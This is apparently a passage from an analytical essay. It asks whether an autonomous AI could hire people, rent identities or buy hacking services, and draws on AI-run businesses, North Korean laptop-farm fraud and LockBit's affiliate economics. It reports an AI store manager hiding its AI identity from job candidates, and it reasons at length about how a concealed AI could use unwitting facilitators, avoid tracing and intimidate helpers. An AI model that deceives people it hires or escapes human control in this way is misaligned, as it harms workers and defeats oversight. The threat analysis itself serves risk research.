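In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to businesses that needed employees. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, with instructions to open a store and make a profit. Luna chose the books, candles and other stock, set the prices and hours, and ran the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line. The shop, Andon Market, opened on 1 April. Reports differ on which model Luna used. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) names Claude Sonnet 4.6, while *A real-life Terminator* (The Star, 2026) names the more capable Claude Opus 4.8.

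A café in Stockholm followed in the middle of the month. Its agent, Mona, ran on Google's Gemini and had a budget of about $21,000. Human baristas made the coffee and took instructions over Slack.

Neither business has made a profit. Five months after the San Francisco project began, its bank balance had fallen to $61,186, according to *全球首例：人类员工因23个班次迟到17次被“AI老板”开除* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relayed a report in *Time*. The average drop was nearly $7,800 a month, though the budget also had to cover opening the store. The café took in $5,700 in its first few weeks, and *The Atlanta Journal-Constitution* (2026) reported that it had less than $5,000 of its budget left after spending much of the rest on one-off costs.

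The café had not recovered by November. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that there were fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the AI model cost at least as much as the café's revenue. This is notable because cheap supervision is supposed to be an AI's advantage as an employer, though a busier café would have spread the expense over more sales.

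Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop except marketing for Andon Labs. The company does gain from the attention, and almost everything known about the agents' decisions comes from the company or its staff. But it has published many embarrassing details, which are easier to believe than a story of smooth success would be.

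### Hiring and ordering

Both agents recruited workers. Luna posted job advertisements, interviewed people by phone and decided whom to hire, and Pirate Wires counted three employees hired by August. Luna also commissioned an artist to paint a mural. Mona, the café's agent, advertised on LinkedIn and, according to Fortune (2026), read the applications, held phone interviews and made the offers. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) adds that Mona arranged electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers and obtained permits for outdoor seating. These tasks went far beyond GPT-4's single errand in 2023, and no one had to click the buttons for the agents.

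Luna chose not to tell some candidates that it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to a summary of Andon Labs' *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. An incident database entry, OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), records that Luna also tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of system errors. Software wrote that entry, so it is weak evidence for the details.

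Andon Labs is the legal employer of everyone at the shop and guarantees their pay, so a candidate who accepted Luna's offer had a contract with a known company that they could sue. Because Luna used its owner's legal identity, it avoided the premium that an unknown employer has to pay. The trials therefore show that current models have the skill to hire people, but not that an AI on its own could get people to accept its offers.

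Mona did worse at ordering goods than at hiring people. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits for a café with a handful of staff. It also ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. According to Andon Labs' account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), Mona suggested cooking the eggs in the high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. On some days the café had too much bread, and on others Mona ordered it too late.

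Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can work from at one time. Once an earlier order drops out of that window, the agent loses track of it. According to Business Today (2026), Mona was also inactive for much of the day, running about every half hour to read messages and make decisions. A worker with an urgent question could not count on an immediate answer.

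### Noticing that an employee was late

The best evidence on checking work comes from a dismissal that Andon Labs announced in August 2026 and called the first known case of an AI boss firing a human. An employee at the San Francisco shop had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna, the AI boss, had written a staff handbook that required a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days and allowed dismissal for further lateness. Luna did not apply the rule because the handbook was no longer in its working memory.

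Luna had cameras in the shop and could message everyone in it, so this was not the usual principal–agent problem, in which the employer can't easily see what the worker does. TechFeed, summarising an article in *The Decoder*, reports that Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals and let the rest pass. On one of those days the employee was working alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late. Other complaints included snacks bought on the company card. Stan reports that Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training over several months, but took no action on the contract.

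People at Andon Labs helped move the decision forward at almost every stage. They asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook and to consider whether the employee was the right fit. Luna first recommended a formal warning. It recommended dismissal only after staff told it that they had already spoken to the employee in person several times without success. Humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

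The company has described its role as much smaller than this. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports the company's position that human managers intervene only if the AI makes an illegal or unethical decision. Tolerating an employee's lateness is not illegal or unethical. Without the extra intervention, the employee might well have kept the job for much longer. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that a human manager would have acted far sooner.

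Andon Labs then replayed the case with other models. The most advanced ones reached the same verdict as Luna, and weaker ones were more hesitant. This suggests that good current models can judge an employee's record sensibly when they are shown it. The decision was delayed for weeks because nothing made the agent look at the record. A reminder to review attendance every Friday might have been enough, much as a simple checking procedure improved Claudius's prices. Such a reminder would help a buyer of errands less, because the buyer has only a worker's photograph to check.

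### Keeping people working for months

The café was still open after nearly seven months, so in one sense an AI has kept a group of people working. *On Running a Real Business*, a post published under Luna's name, says that the shop's agent makes dozens of decisions a day without human approval, such as ordering tinned seafood and changing the staff schedule. When the checkout tool broke, the agent had to take the problem to "the Board", its name for the people above it.

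The employees deserve much of the credit. When the bread did not arrive, the baristas took sandwiches off the menu. They explained about the eggs and displayed the strangest deliveries to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". Kajetan Grzelczak, whom Mona had hired, told AFP that "ordering isn't really her best suit" (The Express Tribune, *An experimental cafe run by AI opens in Stockholm*, 2026). The staff could make up for a poor manager because they knew what a café is for and wanted it to work.

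An AI with something to hide would lose most of that help. With unwitting workers, it would have to catch its own errors, and Mona and Luna were bad at keeping track of their earlier decisions. Its workers might also be less patient than the staff in San Francisco, who had guaranteed wages and a human company to complain to. Even so, some of those staff described working under an AI manager as "nauseating and disgusting", according to Ynetnews.

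The poor results of 2026 are a weak guide to what an AI could manage in a few years. Developers are working on the weakness in memory, and better tools turned Claudius from a loss-making shopkeeper into a moderately successful one within a year. Petersson expects training on more business tasks to improve future models further. At present, an agent can hire a small team and give it work, but it has needed attentive staff and a human owner to keep the team on course.

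### Whether a model would refuse

All of these businesses were legal, and none of the trials measured whether a model would refuse to recruit someone for a crime. Project Vend offers a few hints. Claudius refused when Anthropic's employees tried to order sensitive items and get instructions for making harmful substances. But it was willing to offer an illegally low wage, and both it and its chief executive were ready to sign a contract for the future delivery of onions, which a 1958 US law forbids. The agents seem not to have known the rules, since they backed down in both cases once a person told them about the problem. A model that refuses only the crimes it recognises would be little protection against a person who gives it one innocent-looking part of a plan at a time.

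Refusals can also hide what a model is able to do. The group that ran the TaskRabbit test later used a stricter method in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). The evaluators stopped helping the model when it got stuck, and altered its behaviour only to get past a refusal. This is a sensible way to study the danger from a misaligned AI, which might not refuse at all. A good record of refusals in ordinary use would therefore offer limited reassurance.

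## North Korean remote workers who rent names, addresses and hands

The agents that ran the shop and the café could rely on Andon Labs' legal identity, but thousands of North Korean programmers have to find one elsewhere. US sanctions ban nearly all business with their country, so American companies cannot lawfully hire them. They have the skills for remote work and can reach employers over the internet, but they lack a name, an address and a work history that an employer will accept, so they pay other people to provide these. They are the closest human equivalent to an AI that could do a job but could not pass the identity check.

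### How the arrangement works

The worker first needs a name to apply under, usually that of a real American. That person may have lent it for a fee or may not know it is being used. Some workers also rent a person's account on a professional networking site, according to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), because an account with years of ordinary activity makes an applicant look real.

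Employers often mail a laptop to a new remote worker. In this scheme the laptop goes to a facilitator, a person who lends others a name, address, bank account or physical presence. The facilitator keeps the laptop running at home while the worker controls it from abroad, often from China or Russia, so the employer sees an American internet connection. Investigators call a home that hosts several of these laptops a laptop farm. The wages go into accounts that facilitators control, and most of the money then moves overseas.

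Some jobs also require someone to appear on camera or in person. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes accomplices who appear on camera in a video interview while the real applicant handles the technical discussion through another channel. By October 2026, the FBI had seen workers pay Americans to attend meetings, take urine tests and give fingerprints on their behalf.

The FBI reports that North Koreans increasingly win jobs and then hire freelancers, usually in Pakistan, India or Nigeria, to do the work for a fraction of the salary. The North Korean then acts only as a broker, profiting from access to an identity that the freelancer lacks.

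Other suppliers rent out identities in bulk. US prosecutors alleged in 2024 that Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, ran a website offering SIM cards and accounts on freelance platforms and payment services. He managed up to 871 "proxy" identities, according to the IRS's *Charges and seizures brought in fraud scheme aimed at denying revenue* (2024). He had sent or received $920,000 since July 2018, which is only about $1,000 per identity over nearly six years, and some of that may have been customers' money passing through.

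### Christina Chapman's laptop farm

The best-documented facilitator is Christina Chapman, who ran a laptop farm in a suburb of Phoenix, Arizona. In the AARP podcast episode *North Korean ‘Laptop Farm’ Scams Target American Companies*, an FBI agent and a *Wall Street Journal* reporter describe how she got the work. Chapman had been living in a trailer without running water in Minnesota and had taken a coding course to find better-paid work. After she posted a course project online, a company contacted her about a job. She did poorly on its coding test, but the company asked her to be the face of its North American branch.

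For three years Chapman received laptops, set them up and labelled each one with the employer's name and the identity in use. She helped with employment paperwork, forged payroll cheques and took wages into her own bank accounts. She also sent 49 laptops and other devices overseas, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. As the workload grew, she hired two assistants.

Chapman's clients got jobs at 309 US companies, including an aerospace manufacturer, a car maker and a major television network. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) also reports two foreign companies, 68 stolen identities and more than $17 million in revenue. When prosecutors first charged her in May 2024, their revenue figure was at least $6.8 million, so early official figures in these cases can be far too low.

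Chapman realised fairly soon that the work was illegal, and wrote in a message that she could go to federal prison for it. But the FBI agent believes she never knew her clients were North Korean and thought they had some connection with China. This matters for an AI that wants to hide its identity. The earlier sections considered workers who think a job is innocent, but Chapman knew she was taking part in a fraud and apparently still did not know who was paying her.

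An employer exposed Chapman by calling the FBI after it noticed discrepancies in a remote worker's addresses and found that the worker's LinkedIn profile seemed superficial. Records showed that the company's laptop had gone to a different address from the one the worker had given, and that a large amount of other equipment had gone there too. Chapman had also posted a TikTok video with the shelves of laptops in the background. Agents searched the house in October 2023 and seized more than 90 laptops. Her handler told her to delete their messages, but the FBI recovered them.

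Chapman later complained online that she had not been paid for the final month. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison. The three clients charged with her were still known only by aliases when the indictment became public, and the US government was offering up to $5 million for information about them and a fourth person.

### What facilitators earned

Chapman charged her clients $176,850, according to the prosecutors' memo described in *An American who helped North Korean IT workers rake in $17.1 million* (Gerut, 2025). That was about 1 per cent of the scheme's $17.1 million revenue, or roughly $59,000 a year. The court ordered her to pay back the full $176,850.

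The risk of prison apparently did not push Chapman's price very high, which is surprising because unknown employers on Mechanical Turk were at a disadvantage even for harmless tasks. She probably accepted so little because she was desperate for steady work and did not expect to get caught. The FBI reports that North Korean workers look for Americans under financial stress who will do as they are asked without question.

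Another prosecuted group kept a larger share. Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, both of New Jersey, helped place workers at more than 100 companies from about 2021 to October 2024. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* reports more than $5 million in revenue and nearly $700,000 in payments to six American facilitators. The facilitators' share was about 14 per cent, or an average of less than $120,000 each for over three years. The Wangs also set up shell companies, with bank accounts but no staff, so that the workers would appear to belong to real US businesses. Kejia Wang, who supervised at least five other facilitators, received 108 months in prison, and Zhenxing Wang received 92.

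These percentages leave out other expenses, such as stolen personal details, forged documents and the cost of moving the money. But if the facilitators were the main expense, renting an identity cost a small share of the wages earned under it. An AI that could hold down a remote job might be able to pay its first facilitator from its first few months' wages.

It would also gain access to the employer's systems. In early 2024, one of the Wangs' overseas partners used a company laptop to take controlled technical data from a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Other workers have copied company files and demanded money after losing their jobs.

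### How large the scheme is

Official announcements from 2025 and 2026 give figures for several groups of facilitators. The law firm Crowell & Moring summarises a set of cases the Justice Department announced in November 2025. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* (Greig, 2026) reports the charges against Michael Bostelle and Juan Pena. As of October 2026, no court had tested those charges.

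| Case | Companies | Revenue | Revenue per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | 311 | $17.1 million | $55,000 |
| Wang and Wang | more than 100 | more than $5 million | about $50,000 |
| Cases announced in November 2025 | more than 136 | more than $2.2 million | about $16,000 |
| Bostelle and Pena (alleged) | about 70 | more than $3 million | about $43,000 |

The average revenue per company is well below a year's pay for most American software developers, so many of the jobs probably ended within months. This agrees with the *Wall Street Journal* reporter's account in the AARP episode that some workers last for years, while others lose their jobs almost at once but still collect some pay. The arrangement can be profitable even when jobs end quickly, if workers can keep applying.

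Estimates for the whole scheme are much higher and much less certain. SecurityWeek reports about 3,000 workers abroad and 1,000 in North Korea, who together earn between $250 million and $600 million a year. Gerut attributes the upper figure to the United Nations. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the US Treasury says the schemes generated nearly $800 million in 2024.

Divided among 4,000 workers, $600 million would be $150,000 each and $800 million would be $200,000 each. The Justice Department says individual workers have earned up to $300,000 a year, so an average of $200,000 is high but possible, especially if many hold several jobs at once. There may also be more than 4,000 workers. The difference between the two estimates is therefore poor evidence that the scheme has grown.

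The cases in the table total about $27 million over several years, less than 4 per cent of the Treasury's figure for 2024 alone. If that figure is even roughly right, prosecutors have found only a small part of the business. In that case, court cases are evidence of how facilitators get caught, but not of how likely any one of them is to be caught.

Searches for laptop farms have covered more sites over time and found fewer devices at each. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected farms in 16 states. The Record reports that eight of these sites, searched in October 2024, had more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices, and the other 21, searched in June 2025, had about 137 laptops. In September 2026 agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices. The average fell from about nine devices per site in the first operation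 to fewer than five in the last, while Chapman alone had more than 90. The three operations may have targeted different kinds of site, but the trend fits the FBI's report that the workers now use more farms with fewer laptops in each, so that they lose less when agents find one.

iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* reports that researchers expected the disruption from the Texas searches to be short-lived. The workers seem able to replace hosts, but smaller farms mean more people to recruit and pay, and each of them could go to the police. Publicity about Chapman's case prompted some people to call the FBI because they had taken a job looking after laptops and now suspected a fraud.

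### Workers who rely on AI models

Many of the workers now use AI to help do their jobs. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) includes a case study of North Koreans who used its Claude models to pass technical interviews and keep their jobs. Some could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without the model. Workers previously needed years of specialised training, which limited how many the state could send out. Anthropic concluded that AI had removed that limit.

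OpenAI was more cautious in saying who its users were. *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025) describes accounts that OpenAI banned because their behaviour matched public reports of the North Korean scheme, though the company could not determine where the users were. In June 2025 OpenAI reported more accounts that had produced material for job applications, and suggested that some of the users might have been hired contractors.

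Anthropic draws a strong conclusion for a company that can see how people use its own models but has only a limited view of the rest of the scheme. Its central observation is still important. If someone who knows little about programming can keep a software job by passing the tasks to a 2025 model, the model is doing much of the work the employer pays for. The person contributes an identity, or access to a rented one, and some judgement about what to ask. Models have improved greatly since then, so the technical work is probably the easiest part of the scheme for an AI to take over.

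### What the state supplied

North Korea trains programmers and also supervises their work. *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026) describes Kim Ki Hyok, whom the US Treasury sanctioned in October 2026 as the leader of a delegation of workers in Russia. His job was to monitor them and make sure they met their earnings targets. Most workers have to record their screens to account for each day, and the government takes an estimated 85 to 90 per cent of the revenue.

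An AI that did the programming itself would need very little of this. It would have no workers to supervise or pay, and it could send out applications without tiring. In this respect, the comparison with North Korea probably understates what a capable AI could do.

The state is harder for an AI to replace in other respects. Kejia Wang travelled to China twice in 2023 to meet people involved in the scheme, including a former classmate he knew was North Korean. A manager who runs five other facilitators and handles millions of dollars may want to meet whoever is behind the business, and an AI could offer only a voice or a video image. Chapman was recruited without a personal connection, but Wang was more useful because he could find and direct other people locally.

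The state also shelters its workers from arrest. Eight of the people charged alongside the Wangs were still at large in April 2026. When investigators arrest a facilitator, the buyers overseas lose some laptops and wages but can hire someone else. North Korea's government will not cooperate with the police, but a data-centre operator usually would, so an AI would have the same protection only if nobody could trace it to the computers it ran on.

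Facilitators can keep money or try to leave. The FBI reports that North Korean workers have responded by threatening violence and by paying Americans to go to laptop hosts' homes and intimidate them. An AI could in principle do the same, but it would then depend on more strangers to control its facilitators.

### What employers changed

The scheme grew quickly when hiring moved online during the pandemic. US employers normally had to inspect new hires' identity documents in person, but the government relaxed this rule. Some companies then checked very little. The FBI released a forged driving licence from Chapman's case that misspells "sex" as "sax".

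Many employers now ask candidates to keep their cameras on, and some use liveness tests, which check that a real person is present and not a recording or a computer-generated face. The FBI recommends asking for several forms of identification, or a US passport, and verifying them live. It also advises companies to keep checking after they hire someone, because no single sign is reliable. Staff in personnel, security and management may each notice something that looks harmless until they share what they have seen.

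These measures have complicated the scheme, because each extra check adds a person whom the worker has to find, pay and trust. The FBI says that workers are turning to paid facilitators partly because companies have become better at detecting them. A worker facing a camera check needs someone to sit in front of the camera, a job much like the interview one on RentAHuman. Holland & Knight warn that a facilitator may also attend an in-person inspection, so that check is not decisive either.

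There is little sign that the checks have stopped the hiring. Chapman's clients tried to get work at two US government agencies and mostly failed. But in July 2026 an FBI official disclosed that the bureau had just found a North Korean working remotely for the federal government (Alger, 2026, *US Government Hired a North Korean IT Worker, FBI Investigating*). *북한인인 줄도 몰랐다"⋯美 연방정부까지 뚫은 北 IT 인력* (설, 2026) notes that the worker was probably a contractor, because direct employees go through extensive background checks. In November a security company told Fox News that it was finding one or two suspected cases a day (*North Korea’s fake IT worker scheme takes dangerous turn as new threats*, 2026). The company benefits if the problem looks serious, and a higher count could reflect better detection, but employers are clearly still receiving these applications.

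Stricter checks also affect honest applicants. The FBI warns of an unusually high risk of false positives, because many of the signs that expose these workers are also normal for people who work from home. A list of banned names can shut out the Americans whose identities the workers stole, some of whom already face tax bills for wages they never received. One employer who had unknowingly hired a North Korean told the *Wall Street Journal* reporter that he now has lunch with every candidate before offering a job. A hired stand-in could go to the lunch, but would have to talk convincingly about the work and attend any later meetings the employer wanted.

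## Ransomware and the rental of hacking skills

Ransomware services seem to let a buyer with money rent technical skills, unlike North Korea's remote workers, who have the skills and rent identities. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that only the attackers can unlock them, and the attackers then demand payment. Most groups now also copy the files first and threaten to publish them. According to Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), the EU police agency's yearly survey of online crime, more than 120 ransomware brands were active in 2025, and some let almost anyone sign up. If signing up were enough, an AI with a few hundred dollars would need no hacking ability of its own.

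### How criminals divide the work

Ransomware developers often leave the attacks to others. *Inside LockBit* (2025) describes one large group whose developers lease their software to affiliates, who break into victims' networks, carry out the attacks and hand over a share of each ransom. The trade calls this ransomware-as-a-service, and those who run the service are its operators. Europol reports that operators may also supply tools for copying data, a website for publishing it, negotiators and channels for laundering the money. Affiliates have a good reason to rent these services, because storing and publishing large amounts of stolen data takes a lot of equipment and effort.

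Affiliates can buy from other specialists too. Initial access brokers find a way into company networks and sell it to someone who will exploit it. "Bulletproof" hosting companies rent out servers and ignore complaints and court requests. They often lease the machines through several intermediaries in different countries, so investigators may spend months asking the wrong firm for records. This protection has limits. Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues (2019), two of whom worked for the Dutch police, were able to study one such provider, MaxiDed, from detailed data on its business in *Platforms in Everything*.

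Some groups sell help with the extortion itself, such as threatening phone calls to the victim. In August 2025 a group called DragonForce began offering to analyse stolen data and write call scripts and letters based on it. Europol says the fee can exceed 20 per cent of the ransom.

### What victims pay

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that ransomware victims paid $820 million in 2025, 8 per cent less than the year before. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* adds that the total may pass $900 million once Chainalysis identifies more payments. The number of attacks rose by half that year, according to TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge*, so the average attack brought in nearly 40 per cent less.

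Most victims now refuse to pay. Chainalysis puts the share who paid in 2025 at 28 per cent. Coveware, a company that helps victims respond, found 23 per cent in the third quarter of that year, according to SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025*. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* reports 48 per cent, but that figure covers only victims whose data the attackers encrypted. Those victims have more reason to pay than a company that still has its files and fears only their publication.

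The size of a typical ransom is also uncertain. Chainalysis found a median of nearly $60,000 for 2025. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports a median of $150,000 and an average of almost $1.9 million for the second quarter of 2026. The two companies see different victims. A few very large payments raised Coveware's average, including some from law firms whose confidential records a group called Silent Ransom had stolen, so the median is a better guide to what an ordinary attacker can expect.

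### One attack, from access to ransom

Suppose an affiliate starts by buying access to a company's network. The Record cites an average price of $439 in 2026, down from about $1,400 in 2023, because sellers now have more access than they can sell. The affiliate explores the network, copies whatever the company would least like to see in public, and runs the ransomware. The victim finds a note with a link to a chat page, bargains for a few days and pays $60,000. If the affiliate keeps the usual 80 per cent, the money ends up like this:

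| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Affiliate, after paying for access | $47,561 |
| Ransomware operator | $12,000 |
| Access broker | $439 |

The affiliate would pay for servers, moving the money and failed attempts out of its share. If one victim in four pays, the affiliate needs four attacks for each ransom, but buying access for all four still costs less than $1,800.

Most people who could afford to buy access to a company's network probably can't turn it into a ransom. If money were all an affiliate needed, newcomers would have bid up the price of access until little profit was left, but the price has fallen by two-thirds. The cheapest access probably leads to companies that could never pay $60,000, but that explains only part of the gap between the price of access and the ransoms. Chainalysis traced about $14 million in payments to access brokers in a year, less than 2 per cent of what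 victims paid in ransoms. It has not identified all the brokers' accounts, but even several times that amount would be a small share.

### Joining LockBit

LockBit is the best case for testing this because outsiders have twice obtained its records. It began in 2019 and was reportedly the most widely used ransomware in the world in 2022. Britain's National Crime Agency secretly entered its systems and took them over in February 2024. In May 2025 an unknown hacker broke into a newer version of the control panel that affiliates use and published its database. Gray, Manatova and colleagues analysed that database, which covers a little over four months from December 2024, in *From Lamborghinis to Ladas* (2025). They checked it against Bitcoin's public record of payments and concluded it was genuine.

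According to the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, affiliates paid thousands of dollars to join LockBit before the police operation. In December 2024 LockBit opened registration to anyone for $777, with an advertisement that promised a Lamborghini and said users could start within five minutes. Europol found that the price had fallen to about $500 by the release of LockBit 5.0 in September 2025.

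The fee gave an affiliate a control panel that produced a copy of the ransomware for each target and a chat page for dealing with the victim. In most such services the victim pays the operator, who passes on the affiliate's share. Affiliates who felt cheated have leaked their groups' secrets in revenge. LockBit instead let affiliates collect the ransom and send it 20 per cent. The operator did not need to trust affiliates he had never met, because only he could unlock the victim's files and he did not do so until his commission arrived. The affiliates still depended on him, and in the leaked chats some victims waited until the next day for "the boss" to come online and decrypt a sample file.

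This addresses the principal–agent problem, but only because the operator holds something the affiliate needs at the end of the job. The buyer of a physical errand can usually withhold only the fee.

### Most affiliates earned nothing

The police data and the leaked database make it possible to follow two groups of affiliates from registration to payment.

| Stage reached | Up to February 2024 | December 2024 to April 2025 |
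|---|---|---|
| Joined | 194 | 75 |
| Prepared an attack | 148 | 54 |
| Negotiated with a victim | 119 | 35 |
| Received a ransom | 80 | 10 |

About 41 per cent of affiliates received at least one ransom in LockBit's best years, compared with 13 per cent in the later group. Gen Digital's *LockBit business model* counts fewer active affiliates in the leak, 40, but also reports that 35 negotiated and ten made money.

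Gray and colleagues report a steeper fall in the payment rate, from 54 to 11.5 per cent, but the first figure is the share of affiliates who prepared attacks and were eventually paid, while the second is the share of targeted companies that paid. Even the fall from 41 to 13 per cent happened partly because the later affiliates had only a few months to succeed. Some of the 75 may never have meant to attack anyone, since Trellix's *Inside the LockBit's Admin Panel Leak* mentions that a group of security researchers had tried out the panel.

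The few affiliates who succeeded earned very unequal amounts. Eighteen victims paid about $2.46 million in total, and one payment made up 86 per cent of it. The other 17 payments averaged roughly $20,000. According to Trellix's figures, five of the ten paid affiliates each collected a single ransom of $6,000 or less and owed LockBit a fifth of it.

LockBit's operator earned far more from affiliates who succeeded than from newcomers who failed, so he was not simply cheating his customers. His commissions came to $466,143, while Gray and colleagues could trace only $9,449 in registration fees. Even if every affiliate had paid, the fees would have totaled less than $57,000. Some people may not have paid at all. Security Blue Team's *Understanding the LockBit Ransomware Breach* reproduces a leaked message offering somebody a free account. It also reproduces one from a victim who had read in the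 ransom note that he could join for $777 and wanted to know the benefits.

The software usually worked, and almost anyone could get it. The unsuccessful affiliates seem to have lacked the skill to get into a worthwhile company and the judgement to set a ransom it would pay. LockBit gave its affiliates labels, including "newbie", "pentester" (a person who tests security by breaking in), "scammer" and "verified". All five verified affiliates earned money, compared with five of the other 70. LockBit may have verified some of them because they had already brought in a ransom, so this doesn't prove that it could predict which affiliates would succeed. But it fits the other evidence that a few capable people earned nearly all the money.

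### How the police damaged trust

When the National Crime Agency took over LockBit's systems in February 2024, it obtained the source code, the website for stolen data and information on all 194 affiliates. It then used LockBit's own pages to publish what it had found and to address the service's customers. *Did LockBit really delete your data if you paid them* (2024) reproduces a message telling affiliates that "LockBit let you down" and that the police looked forward to catching up with them.

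Several of the disclosures concerned broken promises. LockBit had not routinely deleted stolen data after victims paid for deletion, and some affiliates apparently had not known this. Some victims had paid for decryption tools that did not work and then got no help. After an attack on a children's hospital in December 2022, LockBit apologised and announced that it had expelled the affiliate responsible. The National Crime Agency found that the affiliate had stayed in the programme, prepared 127 attacks and received several ransoms. These disclosures hurt LockBit with victims as well as affiliates, because companies have less reason to pay a seller known to break its promises.

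In May 2024 the British, American and Australian governments named Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, as LockBit's administrator and sanctioned him. Britain's National Crime Agency reported that by then the number of active affiliates had dropped to 69 and monthly attacks in the UK were down by 73 per cent. The agency was assessing its own operation, but LockBit's leaked database and Europol's later account both support its view that the group never fully recovered.

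Gray and colleagues suggest that LockBit cut its entry fee and stopped vetting people because its best affiliates had left. This brought in customers it could not control. Two of them attacked Russian public bodies (a department of Moscow's city government and a small municipality), although Russian-speaking groups usually avoid targets at home. LockBit apologised to both victims, blamed its rivals or enemies, and provided free decryption, which failed in both cases. Version 5.0 of the ransomware checks a computer's location to avoid infecting Russian-language systems, so the restriction does not depend on customers obeying it.

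Skilled affiliates can move between services. When a rival service, RansomHub, shut down in the spring of 2025, one of its affiliates was negotiating with a victim company and continued the negotiation after moving to LockBit. The affiliate told the company that it was really paying "independent researchers". An attacker like this can replace a ransomware service within days, but someone who depends on the service for skill as well as software has much more to lose when it closes.

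### What open markets have sold

An unskilled affiliate might still hope to buy each missing part of an attack from a specialist. *Plug and Prey* (van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018) is the largest study of whether this was possible. It covers eight anonymous marketplaces that operated between 2011 and 2017, from Silk Road to AlphaBay. Most of the trade was in drugs, but about 44,000 listings were for digital or miscellaneous goods, and the researchers used software to sort these.

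The researchers began with a prediction from economics that a market of strangers should suit standard products, because a disappointed buyer can easily switch sellers. Something made for one customer, such as malware for a particular target, requires a longer relationship and should be traded privately or not at all. The researchers listed the parts that various online crimes need, including malware, hosting, access to infected computers and ways to turn stolen data into cash. They then looked for each part on the marketplaces and used buyers' reviews to estimate sales.

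Sellers offered nearly every part, but usually in a narrow range and to few buyers. Of the ten categories that served other criminals, "cash-out" had about 237,000 reviews, or 91 per cent of the total, while malware had around 2,400 and hosting had 120. Even the cash-out figure overstates how much work a buyer could hand over, because the best-selling items were card numbers and guides to making money, and customers still had to commit the fraud themselves. Sales to other criminals came to at least $8 million over the whole period, and fewer than 10 per cent of sellers took 80 per cent of the revenue.

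Van Wegberg and colleagues did not cover affiliate programmes, which are poorly suited to such marketplaces, so their figures do not measure the ransomware trade. The figures are still evidence against the idea that a buyer in those years could have assembled a complete attack from marketplace listings.

Open markets also attract cheats, as Herley and Florêncio argued in 2009. Their case rests partly on prices that make no sense if the goods are real. In one chat they cite, somebody valued 40,000 financial accounts, supposedly holding $10 million, at less than $500. A seller who could empty those accounts, or knew someone who could, would never accept that price. Either the accounts were worthless or the difficult part was getting the money out. The same reasoning applies to network access priced at $439.

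Buying software from strangers was even riskier. Researchers had found kits for building fake login pages that secretly sent every stolen password to the kit's author as well as the buyer, letting the author collect them without doing the work or taking the risk. Most of the people cheated this way were beginners. Herley and Florêncio accused security companies of recruiting more of them by exaggerating the profits, and LockBit later used its Lamborghini to attract recruits in the same way.

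Europol's account of 2025 suggests that trust between strangers is still a problem, even though the chat channels and marketplaces in these two studies are long gone and newer platforms have had time to improve. Marketplaces don't last as long as they used to, so traders have little chance to build a reputation. Many administrators plan from the start to vanish with their users' money at the first sign of trouble, which defeats the purpose of escrow. Smaller, specialised platforms have gained ground, partly because their administrators can vet or limit the members.

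### Why the better services want a record

Europol sorts ransomware groups by how open they are. Public programmes take nearly anyone. Semi-closed groups recruit affiliates individually, looking for skill, trustworthiness and sometimes shared political views. Closed groups such as Cl0p write their own software, run much of their own equipment and carry out their own attacks, usually with people who have worked together for years.

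Qilin, one of the most active public programmes in 2025, lets affiliates keep a generous 80 to 85 per cent of the ransom. But LockBit's operator told an interviewer that its $777 panel was only the basic version, and that people who proved themselves as experienced attackers would get a better one. An unknown buyer could therefore pay the entry fee and still not get the service that successful affiliates used.

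The operators are cautious with good reason. An incompetent affiliate takes up the time of the one person who can decrypt files, and a reckless one may attack a hospital or a Russian ministry and draw police attention to the whole group. A deposit or high entry fee deters people who aren't serious and can cover some of the damage, but it does little to keep out undercover officers, whose employer can afford it. References from known criminals and a history of real attacks are much harder for the police to provide, since officers generally cannot extort companies to build a reputation.

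Old connections seem to matter a lot in ransomware. Europol finds that Qilin, Akira and Black Basta are linked to Conti, a large ransomware group that no longer exists. Black Basta's internal chats leaked in 2025, and Europol expects its members to continue under another name. An anonymous AI would have no former colleagues to vouch for it. It could build a record through successful attacks, but it would have to start in a public programme, where it would need the skill it had hoped to rent.

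### When the buyer can already hack

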